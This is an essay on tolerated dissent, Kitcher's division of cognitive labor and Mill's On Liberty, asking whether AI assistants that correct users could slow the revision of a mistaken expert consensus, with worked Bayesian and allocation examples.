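# Tolerated Dissent, the Division of Cognitive Labor, and AI Correction at Scale

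## The question and the ideas it rests on

Philosophers of science have long argued that a research community finds its mistakes sooner when some members keep defending or working on views that most of their colleagues have rejected. The idea belongs to social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how groups acquire knowledge. It goes back at least to John Stuart Mill, who defended dissent in 1859 partly because the majority might be wrong. Since about 1990, philosophers and economists have also modeled it mathematically. A few AI assistants now answer factual questions for a very large public, and their makers want them to correct users whose beliefs conflict with the evidence. These corrections do good when the experts are right, but when the experts are wrong, a great many similar corrections might delay the discovery of the error.

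Suppose today's assistants had existed in March 2020, and several thousand people, each in a separate conversation, had said that the new coronavirus lingers in the air of closed rooms and infects people who breathe it in. An assistant that followed the leading health authority, the World Health Organization (WHO), would have corrected them all. On March 28, the WHO tweeted "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne". Scientific American's *A Fight About Viruses in the Air Is Finally Over* describes this as a shameful moment. The WHO held that the virus spread through large droplets that soon fall to the ground and through contaminated surfaces, and it called the contrary claim misinformation.

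The WHO took twenty-one months to reverse its position. In July 2020, after 238 aerosol scientists had published an open letter, it replied that nobody had demonstrated transmission through aerosols from speaking or breathing. It began to promote ventilation that November, called aerosols important in April 2021 while avoiding the word "airborne", and in December 2021 stated on one page of its website that airborne transmission matters at both short and long range. Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022), who were parties to the dispute, trace these steps in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* and argue that the delay held back advice on masks and ventilation and led to spending on surface disinfection and plexiglass screens.

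A consensus is the view that most qualified members of a community accept at a given time, whether or not it is true. The airborne case shows how much the consensus depends on who counts as qualified. According to *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, most members of the WHO's advisory group on infection control were hospital clinicians, and no aerosol scientist co-authored either its running guideline or the review it commissioned. The view labeled "misinformation" was already a respectable opinion among people who study how particles move through air.

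### Why a correction can be right for each person

An assistant can give a user the best available answer and still be wrong. Bayesian updating, the standard account of how to revise a belief in light of evidence, makes this precise. A Bayesian starts with odds on a claim and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

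Take a field in which a strong consensus is right nineteen times in twenty. Someone who knows only that should give a rejected view odds of 1 to 19, or 5%. Now let her observe something, perhaps an outbreak that reached the far side of a large hall. Say that 60% of people in her position would see such a thing if the rejected view were true, and 20% if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 3, and her new odds are

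1/19 × 0.6/0.2 = 3/19,

which is a probability of about 14%. An assistant that tells her she is probably mistaken has judged her evidence correctly.

Ten people in that position hold more evidence than one. Suppose that six of them have seen such an outbreak and four have not. Each failure to see one has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.8, or one half, so the pooled odds are

1/19 × 3⁶ × (1/2)⁴ ≈ 2.4,

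a probability of about 71%. Not one of the ten has good reason, alone, to think the rejected view more likely than not, and together they do. Had only two of the ten seen an outbreak, pooling would have pushed the probability down to about 0.2%, so the exercise can sink a rejected view as well as rescue it. It also requires that the observations be independent. Six people who have all read the same article have one piece of evidence among them.

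The corrections in this example do harm only if the six people, hearing that they are probably wrong, drop the subject and never report what they saw. Economists know a similar loss as an information cascade, which Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* illustrates with a bag of red and blue marbles. People draw three marbles each in private and then announce, one after another, which color they think fills most of the bag. You are fourth in line, you have drawn two blue and one red, and the three people ahead of you have all said "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two reds, which is enough to cancel your own draw, and the other two announcements add a little more evidence for red. So you say "red", and so does everyone behind you, for the same reason. Although everyone has reasoned correctly, the group can settle on the wrong color even when all the draws together point to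 the right one, because the later announcements no longer reveal what the speakers drew.

### Belief and pursuit

Unlike participants in the marble game, who are given evidence, researchers have to gather it, so philosophers distinguish believing a theory from pursuing it, that is, working on it. The distinction comes from Larry Laudan, who held that scientists appraise theories in two contexts, acceptance and pursuit. *Rationally warranted promise* builds an economic account of pursuit. *What Should We Do in Science* gives a practical reason why pursuit needs its own standard. Money and labor are limited, so a community must choose among research programs, and a new program cannot have much success to show before anyone has developed it. A researcher may therefore reasonably spend three years on a theory they give a 14% chance of being true, especially if few others are working on it. Philip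 Kitcher's example is a chemist who stays with phlogiston, the supposed substance of fire, while colleagues switch to oxygen.

People often mistake reasons for working on a theory for reasons for believing it. Cabrera finds this confusion in the dispute over string theory, a candidate theory of fundamental physics with little experimental support, both among critics who accuse string theorists of betraying the scientific method and among defenders who want to widen that method. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because philosophers disagree about what it means to choose a theory. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*, notes that some realists think accepting a theory involves believing it is at least approximately true, which anti-realists deny.

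Dissent here includes both openly holding or defending a view that the consensus rejects and working on that view. An assistant's statement that a view is probably false bears directly on whether to believe it. Whether the statement also leads people to stop working on the view is a separate, empirical question.

### What is rational for one and for many

In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks examine the claim that rational individuals can form irrational groups and irrational individuals can form rational ones. In their model, each scientist repeatedly chooses among a few actions, such as which treatment to give the next patient, and sees the outcome along with those of close colleagues. A method is a rule for using that record to make the next choice. The thesis covers several claims, some true and some false, depending on how one defines success for a person and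 for a group. Two of the theorems suggest that a good rule for a community may permit, or even require, every member to use a method that would be irrational for a scientist working alone. A researcher who never leaves a favorite theory may learn nothing in isolation, but in a community that stubbornness can either hold back progress or keep results coming in on an option that everyone else gave up too early.

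Zollman describes exploration as a public good, because the person who tries a probably inferior option takes the risk alone, while everyone who hears the result benefits. This is part of the reason people who consider only their own success explore less than the group needs.

This does not mean that communities need unreasonable members. In *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, Rich and Liu (2024) urge skepticism toward explanations that attribute the success of real groups to their members' irrationality, and they reinterpret information cascades as a problem of cooperation. Zollman also declines to call people irrational for speaking against the crowd on the basis of private evidence, since they may be acting for the benefit of those who decide later.

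### Networks

How far a stubborn researcher's results spread depends on who hears about them. A network consists of nodes, here people or AI systems, and links along which they share results or opinions. Two linked nodes are neighbors. In the model of Mayo-Wilson and colleagues, scientists learn only their neighbors' results, so anyone more distant can influence them only through the people in between. Four simple network shapes recur in this literature.

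| Network of ten nodes | Who shares a link | Number of links | Most steps between two nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | Each with the next | 9 | 9 |
| Ring | Each with the next, and the last with the first | 10 | 5 |
| Star | One hub with all the others | 9 | 2 |
| Complete graph | Everyone with everyone | 45 | 1 |

A widely used assistant resembles the hub of a star network, and hubs help in some of the models that Zollman surveys and hurt in others. When people only average or vote on opinions they already hold, and all are equally reliable, the group does better in a ring or a complete graph than in a star, where the hub's opinion counts too often. When some people are more reliable than others, the best networks give the more reliable people more links. By that reasoning, an AI system that beats most people on factual questions would belong at the center. But these models leave out new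 evidence. The hub of a star also hears from everyone, whereas an assistant that has just corrected one user does not ordinarily pass that user's observation on to the next.

### The argument in five steps

The philosopher Joe Slater comes close to stating the worry in *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up*. Slater argues that a chatbot that faithfully reproduces its training material may strengthen orthodox views and entrench errors that most experts share. Slater's main concern is people who already hold the standard view, such as a researcher who checks a false belief with a chatbot and becomes more confident in it. AI correction, in which an assistant tells a user that a belief is mistaken and gives the view it takes to be right, instead affects people who start out in the minority. It can slow the revision of a mistaken consensus only if five things are all true.

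1. The expert majority is sometimes wrong on questions that assistants correct. Experts err even in mathematics. In 1960 Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method of multiplication could do fundamentally better than the one children learn at school, and a 23-year-old student refuted the conjecture within a week, a story told in Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers*. A list of famous reversals cannot show how often this happens, however, because it omits the much longer list of rejected views that stayed rejected. Nor is AI always on the side of received opinion: Aaronson (2026), in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*, describes how an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had made in 1946.

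2. Errors come to light sooner when some people keep pursuing the rejected view. *Value of independence between experts* grants that no purely formal proof can establish that more autonomous experts are more reliable, and rests the case on a mechanism: groups that bring a greater range of critical viewpoints to bear are less likely to accept a hypothesis in error. Zollman reports that variety helps on hard problems and does little on easy ones, and that preserving it delays agreement, which is a plain loss whenever the majority was right.

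3. AI correction moves people off minority views, including well-founded ones. Chatbots can certainly change minds, by about a fifth on average in the conspiracy-theory experiment covered by Science Media Centre New Zealand's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*, but the researchers had instructed that chatbot to persuade. Ordinary assistants work under other rules. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, factual answers should stress the positions with the strongest scientific support and should not shift merely to agree with the user, yet the assistant should not try to persuade either. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents these rules partly as a target that the models do not yet meet perfectly.

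4. It moves many people in the same direction. A doctor with a mistaken conviction misleads one practice, and the doctor in the next town may hold a different one. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), the equivalent document for the Claude models, acknowledges that nudging a large number of people at once could have an outsized effect on society, and lists "homogenization of views" among the results to avoid. Anthropic also wants Claude to say when things are false, and to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. If Claude did that well, its corrections would not all favor the majority. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (2026) models the opposite extreme, an AI that hands every researcher who asks the methods of whoever is currently doing best, and measures how long the community's methods stay varied.

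5. The people it moves include some whose research, data, money or attention would have exposed the error. This is easy to overlook, because a change in public opinion need not touch research at all. It is hard to imagine a chatbot talking the 238 aerosol scientists out of their own field. A hospital engineer wondering whether to measure the air on a ward, or a foundation deciding whether to pay for the study, seems much easier to discourage.

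### The case for correcting people

Most beliefs that conflict with a strong consensus are false. At the rate assumed in the calculation above, an assistant that left a hundred such beliefs unchallenged would leave ninety-five people in error to avoid challenging five who were right. Some of those errors harm the believer, as when someone refuses a treatment that works, and some harm other people. In *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested AI debunking on 1,224 American adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. It would be perverse to count any resulting drop in belief as a loss to inquiry.

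Assistants that simply agree with people also do damage. In a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain on a study of this tendency, an expert warned that it could reinforce users' positions even when those positions are mistaken. The *Model Spec* includes the case of a user who says that television newscasters can read their thoughts, where agreeing is the wrong response.

Uncorrected believers also usually contribute little to the discovery of error. Dissent helps a community through the evidence and arguments it produces, and a person who declines a vaccine because of a rumor usually produces neither. A few competent people working on the rejected view may be enough, which would leave an assistant free to correct nearly everybody else. But the assistant would have trouble identifying those few. In March 2020, an engineer with sound reasons to suspect that COVID-19 was airborne could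 have typed the same sentence as someone repeating a claim from a group chat.

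## Mill's argument for tolerating dissent, and its limits

John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher and economist, thought no one could pick out the useful dissenters in advance, so he concluded that a society should let all of them speak. The second chapter of his *On Liberty* (1859) is still the best-known defense of this view. In it, Mill argues against coercion, whether by law or by public hostility. He denies that a whole people may silence even one person, and most of his reasons concern what everyone else would lose.

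### Four reasons to hear a rejected opinion

Mill argues that a suppressed opinion may be true. He recalls Socrates, whom an Athenian court put to death for impiety, and the emperor Marcus Aurelius, who persecuted Christianity although Mill thought him the gentlest and most enlightened ruler of the ancient world. Marcus Aurelius is the more telling example because he shows that people who are neither fools nor tyrants can suppress the truth. General agreement is not a safe guide either. Mill observes that people who distrust their own judgment tend to trust "the world" instead, by which they mean their own party, church or class, and that the causes that make someone an Anglican in London would have made the same person a Buddhist in Beijing.

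More often, Mill thinks, the opinion is partly true. When Rousseau attacked civilization in the eighteenth century, educated people admired it almost without reserve. Mill judges that they were nearer the truth than Rousseau, but that they had overlooked the worth of a simple life and the damage done by an artificial one. A judge who had to mark Rousseau's whole doctrine true or false would have marked it false and rejected those points too. On the great open questions of politics, Mill therefore wants people to encourage the minority opinion as well as tolerate it, since it represents whatever the majority is neglecting.

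Even if the accepted opinion is the whole truth, people who never hear it attacked hold it as a prejudice. Someone who believes in oxygen but cannot say what was wrong with phlogiston does not know why that belief is right. Mill exempts mathematics, where all the argument is on one side. Holding a belief as a prejudice also makes errors harder to correct, because people who do not know the grounds for a belief cannot notice when those grounds no longer hold. Mill writes that where people believe on authority, they can hardly ever reject an accepted view "wisely and considerately", though they may still drop it rashly.

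Finally, a doctrine that nobody disputes may lose its meaning. Most Christians of Mill's day agreed that the poor are blessed, but their conduct followed the customs of their nation or class. The early Christians, who had to defend their creed, lived by it. This seems right about creeds but much less so about working knowledge, since a surgeon will keep scrubbing up even if nobody disputes germ theory.

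### Acting on a fallible opinion

Mill argues that people who silence an opinion because they are sure it is false treat their own certainty as absolute certainty and decide the question for everyone else. He also considers the objection that governments may, with due care, stop a dangerous falsehood from spreading, since they already levy taxes and fight wars on judgments that may be mistaken and nobody concludes that they should do neither.

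Mill's reply turns on what makes confidence reasonable. People may act on an opinion that has survived every opportunity to refute it. If they assume its truth in order to prevent its refutation, they destroy the thing that entitled them to be confident. The odds from the earlier Bayesian example make the point exact. Suppose that open criticism would expose a false theory eight times in ten and would never defeat a true one. A true theory then survives with probability 1 and a false one with probability 0.2, so survival multiplies the odds in the theory's favor by

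1 / 0.2 = 5,

and odds of 2 to 1 become 10 to 1. If nobody may criticize the theory, it survives whether it is true or false. The ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 2 to 1 however many years go by.

Mill used Newtonian physics as an example, arguing that people could trust it so completely only because anyone was free to question it. Physicists did question it, and early in the twentieth century Einstein replaced it with a theory that Newton's closely approximates.

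On this account, a doctor may prescribe, a health agency may publish guidance, and an assistant may tell a user that she is wrong, without claiming to be infallible. But this depends on people actually criticizing the theories they rely on. If everyone is free to attack a theory but no competent person does, its survival is again no evidence that it is true.

### Silencing, contradicting and homogenizing

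Silencing an opinion means keeping people from stating or hearing it, whereas contradicting it means telling its holder that it is wrong, which leaves them free to answer. Homogenization is the loss of variety in beliefs, questions or methods when many people rely on the same source. It can happen even if nobody silences or contradicts anyone.

Mill opposes silencing people and wants them to contradict one another more. He thinks people correct their mistakes through discussion as well as experience, because few facts can be understood without interpretation. Writing about personal conduct in chapter 4, he wishes that people would point out one another's faults more freely than politeness allows. An assistant that explains to a user why she is mistaken, and responds to her reply, supplies the discussion he wants. In Mill's England the law punished few heretics. Social stigma was the main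 deterrent to dissent, and people who could lose their living over an opinion learned to disguise it. A chatbot in a private conversation has an advantage over neighbors in this respect, because it cannot shun anyone or refuse them a job.

The privacy of a conversation between one user and one assistant also has a drawback, because no bystander hears the argument. Mill expects argument to benefit the calmer bystander, who hears both sides. He does not expect it to convert committed partisans, and grants that free discussion often hardens them.

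Mill also thinks it is not enough to learn opponents' arguments from one's own teachers, who present them together with the refutations. People should hear the arguments from someone who believes them and defends them as well as possible. An assistant that summarizes a rejected view and then explains what is wrong with it does what those teachers do, and if everyone consults it, everyone hears the same hostile summary. But where real opponents are lacking, Mill accepts an imagined one who has the best arguments a skillful devil's advocate could find. A user can get those arguments from an assistant in seconds if she thinks to ask for them.

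A verdict is worse when it comes without reasons. Mill argues in chapter 3 of *On Liberty* that adopting an opinion on grounds one does not find conclusive tends to weaken one's reason. The podcast episode *AI and the Future of Finding Information* (2026) contrasts a search engine, which offers 40,000 results on Thomas Jefferson, with a chatbot that gives one authoritative answer. People using the search engine can see that there are many sources, even though few read far into the results.

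In the same chapter, Mill calls other people's customs presumptive evidence of what their experience has taught them, which deserves some deference. But their experience may have been too narrow, they may have misread it, or the custom may not suit the person asked to follow it. Chatbots have shown something like this deference. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) reports a study in which six chatbots backed an existing policy about 70% of the time, but backed the same trade-off only about 34% of the time when the question presented it as new. Their advice on recipes and home heating showed no clear bias. Some of the gap may be reasonable, since people have at least shown that they can live with a policy already in force. Still, the chatbots appear to have relied heavily on what is customary when they should have relied on arguments about the policy. The result doesn't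 show whether they treat factual claims the same way.

Mill also describes homogenization. He complains that his contemporaries "read the same things, listen to the same things, see the same things". The causes he blames include education, trade and better communications, which don't silence anyone. His historical evidence is poor because it relies on a caricature of China as having stood still for thousands of years. His reasoning is better. He argues that where people think for themselves, a society has as many independent sources of improvement as it has members. He adds that conformity does not prevent change, "provided all change together". A company that retrains its AI assistant can, within days, change the answer that millions of people receive. This could correct an error very quickly, but someone must first find the error without relying on the assistant.

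### Stubbornness, rivals and criticism

Twentieth-century philosophers of science asked what kind of dissent inquiry needs. Karl Popper, who made criticism the mark of science, left some room for stubbornness. In a 1970 essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, he writes that scientists who give in to criticism too easily will never discover the real power of their theories. Such stubbornness can be reasonable because a theory yields a prediction only together with other assumptions, for instance about the instruments or about what else is nearby, so a failed prediction shows that something is wrong without showing what. When Uranus strayed from its expected path, astronomers who stood by Newton proposed an unseen planet and found Neptune. They also proposed an unseen planet to explain Mercury's unexpected motion, but that planet does not exist, and the error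 was in Newton's theory.

No rule about how stubborn to be would have separated those cases beforehand. *Popper's Flirt with Dogmatism* objects that Popper offers no objective measure of how much dogmatism is right, and so permits any amount. Rowbottom (2011), in *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*, replies that it is a mistake to look for one attitude that suits every scientist. Some members of a community can defend and develop the dominant theory while others attack it, and the task is then to balance the numbers in each group. Individuals no longer have to strike the balance themselves, but this proposal does not specify what the balance should be.

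Paul Feyerabend went beyond tolerating existing dissenters. He urged scientists to keep developing rivals to a theory that seems to be doing well, because its failures often show only against an incompatible alternative (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin 2026, *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*). His favorite example was Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny grains in water. The grains draw their motion from the heat of the water, which the second law of thermodynamics, as physicists then understood it, forbade. Botanists and physicists had watched the jiggling since the 1820s, but nobody could measure the exchange of heat directly, so nobody could show that it broke the law. In 1905 Einstein used the rival theory, which treats heat as the motion of molecules, to predict how far the grains should drift, and Jean Perrin's measurements agreed. An observation available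 for about eighty years became a refutation only after some people had worked out the alternative. One well-chosen case cannot show how often this happens. But if it happens even occasionally, a community that drops every rival will keep seeing anomalies and mistake them for curiosities.

In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), Helen Longino argues that data support a hypothesis only in light of background assumptions. An anthropologist who believes that male hunting drove human evolution sees chipped stones as hunting weapons, while one who believes that women's gathering drove it sees them as tools for preparing plants. People who share an assumption rarely notice it, so criticism has to come from someone who doesn't share it. For this to work, Longino argues, a community needs recognized places for criticism, standards that critics can appeal to, and a fairly equal distribution of intellectual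 authority among qualified members. It must also change its views in response to criticism.

An assistant gives people a place to object at any hour, but responsiveness to their objections is harder to achieve. *MillStone* (2025), a test inspired by *On Liberty*, measures whether nine language models change their stance on debatable issues when given arguments. This is worth measuring, but Longino asks for a change in what the community accepts, which would require someone to collect the good objections and act on them.

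### Three objections to Mill

Mill calls it a "pleasant falsehood" that truth always triumphs over persecution, and lists a dozen or so religious movements that persecutors crushed. He is thus less naive than critics imply when they charge him, as they often do, with assuming that discussion favors truth. The only advantage he grants truth is that people can keep rediscovering it until it reappears at a time when nobody manages to suppress it. He is more hopeful about open discussion, where he expects wrong opinions to yield gradually to fact and argument. This expectation fits poorly with his remark that ninety-nine people in a hundred cannot judge a matter that is not self-evident, and it ignores organizations that pay to spread doubt. The best defense of his position compares open discussion with censorship. Anyone who wants to remove false opinions must first identify them, with the same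 fallible judgment that produced the errors. This is a strong reply to censors, but it does not help an editor or a funder choose between two proposals.

Attention is limited, so not every dissenting opinion can get a hearing. Mill wants every opinion that contains some truth to be "so advocated as to be listened to", but listening, unlike permission to speak, takes up other people's time. Thomas Kuhn, the historian who described how scientists normally work within a framework they do not question, pointed out that a scientist who stopped to examine every anomaly would get little done. AI may make the shortage of attention worse. *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science* (2026), which discusses a platform for scientific debate that includes AI agents, warns that quickly produced explanations add to the work of the people deciding which ones deserve a hearing.

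Mill partly accepts this objection. He agrees that the number of undisputed doctrines will grow as knowledge improves, and he calls this process inevitable and indispensable, healthy when the opinions are true and dangerous when they are false. Rowbottom's division of roles also helps, since it spares most researchers from examining every rival. An assistant can attend to any number of users at once, but it cannot by itself relieve the shortage of researchers with the time and equipment to follow up what the users have noticed.

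Philip Kitcher's objection is about who pays. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) he considers research into whether some disadvantaged group is naturally less able than others. If the public comes to believe that it is, the group suffers a large loss, *L*. If the research refutes the claim, the group makes a small gain, *G*, because old prejudices tend to survive refutation. Let *a* be the probability that the public ends up believing the claim. In a simplified version of Kitcher's reasoning, the group's expected gain is

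(1 − *a*)*G* − *aL*,

which is negative whenever *a* is greater than *G*/(*G* + *L*). With a loss nine times the gain, a 10% chance of public belief is the break-even point. And *a* may be high even if the claim is false, since people who already half believe it will take weak evidence as proof.

Mill did set a limit for harm. He would let people print that corn dealers starve the poor, but not shout it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The harm Kitcher describes can occur without a mob. Mill also argues more generally that an opinion's usefulness is itself open to dispute, so whoever bans a view as harmful needs to be as infallible as someone who bans it as false. Kitcher does not propose a ban, partly because people would conclude that the authorities were hiding the truth. He argues that researchers may have a moral duty to leave such questions alone. His argument counts against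 the idea that all dissent deserves encouragement, and it gives an AI assistant a good reason to contradict poorly supported claims of this kind.

### Language models and orthodoxy

Several recent authors have applied these ideas to language models. *The Denario project* (2025), which presents AI agents for scientific research, warns of "perpetual normal science" in Kuhn's sense and of Feyerabend's nightmare, a science with only one theory. This could happen if the agents converged on the same training data, designs and goals, and if later models then learned from papers that earlier ones had written. How far these conditions hold is an empirical question.

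Slater gives an example from the study of Mill himself, where chatbots repeat the common claim that Mill thought everyone should always do whatever has the best consequences. This conflicts with a passage in *Utilitarianism* where Mill mentions things we wish people would do but don't think they are obliged to do. A student who believes the chatbot may never meet the other reading. But Slater also notes that many philosophy books make the same claim, so a student with a textbook could be just as misled. The chatbot makes matters worse if it replaces a variety of books, some of which interpreted Mill correctly.

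A correct answer can have a similar effect. According to *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, a system narrows its users' access to knowledge if it keeps offering one explanation where several are valid. The users may not notice, whereas someone who reads a list of banned books at least knows there is something to look for. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* describes a concern raised by the researchers Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett, which they call an "illusion of exploratory breadth." Scientists under this illusion believe they are surveying all the options when their tools have already determined which sources to consult or how to frame the question.

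Ramsoomair (2025), in *Pressing Matters*, argues that language models reduce "epistemic friction", José Medina's term for the resistance between perspectives that lets people challenge a prevailing view. This oversimplifies AI correction, because a user meets more friction when an assistant contradicts them than when it flatters them. Any loss of friction comes later, when users who have all received the same correction talk to each other and find nothing to disagree about.

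The philosopher Dan Williams welcomes the convergence. In an essay reported by the Ukrainian outlet Hvylya, he argues that language models could undo much of social media's damage by drawing people back toward evidence and expertise. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) finds no agreement on how large the opposite danger is in science. Williams and Slater may both be right, because they are thinking of different groups. Converging on what experts believe would correct many errors in a public divided among conspiracy theories, but fewer in a research field of a few hundred people who already agree. The field's remaining dissenters may be the only people looking for the errors it still has.

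## Kitcher's mathematics of dividing researchers between rival theories

Rowbottom wanted a community to balance the scientists who defend its dominant theory against those who attack it, but he did not say how many of each it needs. Two decades earlier, Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) had shown how one might calculate such a number. The division of cognitive labor is how a community's members are distributed among rival theories or methods. Kitcher introduces the problem with a fable about the end of phlogiston. Just before noon on April 23, 1787, the evidence supports the phlogiston theory to degree 0.51 and Lavoisier's new chemistry to degree 0.49. At noon Lavoisier performs an experiment that swaps the two numbers. Once the news spreads, every rational chemist switches to the new chemistry.

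Each chemist has followed the evidence, but the community has used its labor badly. In the morning nobody was developing the new chemistry, and a little later everyone has switched to it and abandoned phlogiston, although the evidence supports the two theories almost equally. Kitcher imagines a philosopher-monarch who directs all research and cares only that the community eventually reaches the truth. This monarch would prefer some of the chemists to be a little less clear-headed. The community optimum is the spread of researchers that gives the community its best chance of reaching the truth, and here it differs from the spread that results when everyone picks the better-supported theory.

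Kitcher thinks the problem can also arise when the evidence favors one theory. Joseph Priestley was probably unreasonable to defend phlogiston for as long as he did, but his persistence did chemistry little harm and gave the old theory every chance to succeed. Kitcher also thinks it was better for geology to have a few people keep working on continental drift than to have everyone drop it.

### The best split between two methods

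Theories are hard to model, so Kitcher begins with methods. In his example, chemists want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs (method I) or guess and build models out of toy parts (method II). Everyone agrees that method I gives an individual the better chance of success, so everyone uses it, and the problem remains unsolved.

Kitcher supposes that if *n* people use method *i*, it succeeds with probability

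*pᵢ*(1 − e^(−*kn*)).

Here *pᵢ* is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited labor, e is about 2.718, and *k* measures how quickly the method responds to effort. Each new person closes the same fraction of the remaining gap between the current chance of success and *pᵢ*. If *k* is 0.5, that fraction is 39%, so the first few people raise the chance of success substantially, while the twentieth adds almost nothing.

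Let *N* be the number of chemists, with *n* of them on method I and the other *N* − *n* on method II. Kitcher assumes that the two methods cannot both succeed, which lets him add their chances:

*p*₁(1 − e^(−*kn*)) + *p*₂(1 − e^(−*k*(*N* − *n*))).

The total is highest when moving one more person would add to one method exactly what it takes from the other. That happens when *p*₁e^(−*kn*) equals *p*₂e^(−*k*(*N* − *n*)), and taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides gives

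*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*.

If 20 chemists all use method I, with *k* = 0.5, *p*₁ = 0.5 and *p*₂ = 0.3, they succeed with probability 0.50. The formula gives *n* = 10 + ln(0.5/0.3) ≈ 10.5, and 11 is very slightly better than 10. With 11 people on method I and 9 on method II, the chance of success is about 0.795. Moving nine people off method I barely lowers its chance of success, because the twentieth person using that method adds less than 0.00002, whereas the first person on method II adds 0.118.

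The best split can be far from even, and everyone should use method I if ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂ is at least *kN*. This can happen when a field is small (small *N*) and its methods respond slowly (small *k*). For example, if there are two chemists and *k* = 0.1, both should use method I, since ln(0.5/0.3) is 0.51 and *kN* is only 0.2.

The size of the benefit also depends on the assumption that at most one method can work. If the two methods succeeded or failed independently, the 11 to 9 split would give a probability of success of about 0.65, and dividing the labor would add 15 percentage points instead of the 30 in Kitcher's version. Kitcher calls the assumption nontrivial but reports qualitatively similar conclusions without it.

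### Why prize seekers spread out

No central authority assigns chemists to methods, so Kitcher asks which methods chemists would choose if they cared only about winning a prize for the discovery. He assumes that if a method succeeds, every chemist using it is equally likely to win. A chemist's chance of winning is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of chemists using it.

| People on I and II | Chance that the community succeeds | Each person's chance on I | Each person's chance on II |
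|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 0 | 0.500 | 0.025 | none there; the first to move would have 0.118 |
| 11 and 9 | 0.795 | 0.045 | 0.033 |
| 13 and 7 | 0.790 | 0.038 | 0.042 |

If all 20 chemists are on method I, anyone who switches to method II improves her chances almost fivefold. Others follow until nobody gains by moving, which happens with 13 on method I and 7 on method II. Those on method II are then slightly better off, but an eighth person there would have a chance of only 0.037, less than she had on method I. Someone moving the other way would lower her chance from 0.042 to 0.036. Kitcher approximates the number on method I at this equilibrium as *n* = *p*₁*N*/(*p*₁ + *p*₂), here 12.5. The greedy chemists' collective chance of success is thus within half a percentage point of what the monarch would have achieved, and far higher than if each had chosen the method most likely to be right.

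Kitcher notes that this happy result requires a rival with decent prospects. If *p*₂ is only 0.05, the probability that the earlier example gave a view rejected by a strong consensus, the best split is 12 to 8, which raises the community's chance of success from 0.50 to about 0.55. But the first person to switch to method II would have a 0.020 chance of winning the prize, against 0.025 for staying with method I, so no prize seeker switches. Competition for credit therefore draws people to a rival with decent prospects but not to one that will probably fail, even when eight of the people on method I are adding almost nothing there.

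Communities can also get stuck when the rival is good. The formula used so far makes the first person on a method the most productive. Kitcher considers another in which a method makes slow progress until enough people have joined. If *m* is the number of people it needs to reach its ceiling, its chance with *n* people is

*pᵢ*(3(*n*/*m*)² − 2(*n*/*m*)³),

and stays at *pᵢ* beyond *m*. Take 100 chemists, ceilings of 0.5 and 0.3 as before, and methods that each need 25 people. Any split that puts at least 25 on each gives the community a chance of 0.80. If everyone starts on method I, however, each has a chance of 0.005, and a person who left alone would have 0.0014. Nobody leaves, and the community stays at 0.50.

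Kitcher attributes the problem to large communities, or more exactly to methods that need many people. A hundred chemists whose methods each needed only five would not get stuck. His remedy is for several people to move together, as when the head of a laboratory changes direction and takes the graduate students along. In the example, five people who do this each have a chance of 0.0062, which is better than if they stay. Others then have reason to join them, and the community ends up split 63 to 37, with its full 0.80 chance of success. But if two of the five give up before anyone else joins, the other three would do better to go back. Anyone who discourages those two, whether a referee, a spouse or an AI assistant, has then reduced the community's chance of success by more than a third.

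### From methods to theories

A method either produces an answer or doesn't, and Kitcher assumes that people can recognize a correct answer. With theories, researchers may back the wrong one and never find out. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the probabilities that the favored theory and its rival are true, with *q*₁ + *q*₂ = 1. Both theories face unsolved problems.

If everyone works on the favored theory and it is true, the community gains *u*₁, the best possible outcome. If it is false, Kitcher counts the wasted effort as a loss of *u*₁. The expected value of putting everyone on it is therefore (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*u*₁. Alternatively, the community can give both theories enough people for a proper test. Let *p* be the chance that a true theory overcomes its problems when it gets that many people. Kitcher assumes that a false one never does. If one theory succeeds and the other fails, the dispute ends correctly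 and the community gains *u*₂, which is less than *u*₁ because only some of the researchers were developing the winner. Otherwise it gains nothing. The expected value is *q*₁*pu*₂ + *q*₂*pu*₂, or simply *pu*₂, so dividing the labor is better when

*pu*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂)*u*₁.

In the phlogiston fable, *q*₁ − *q*₂ is 0.02. Even if a true theory has only a 50% chance of solving its problems and a divided community gains only half as much, the left side is 0.25*u*₁ and the right side is 0.02*u*₁.

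The condition fails if a true theory would probably not solve its problems in the time available, or if the community needs results at once and would lose a great deal by dividing the labor. It also fails when one theory is much more probable than the other. With the generous values *p* = 0.8 and *u*₂ = 0.9*u*₁, the left side is 0.72*u*₁, and dividing the labor is worthwhile only if the favored theory's probability is below 86%. A consensus that is right 95% of the time is well above that limit.

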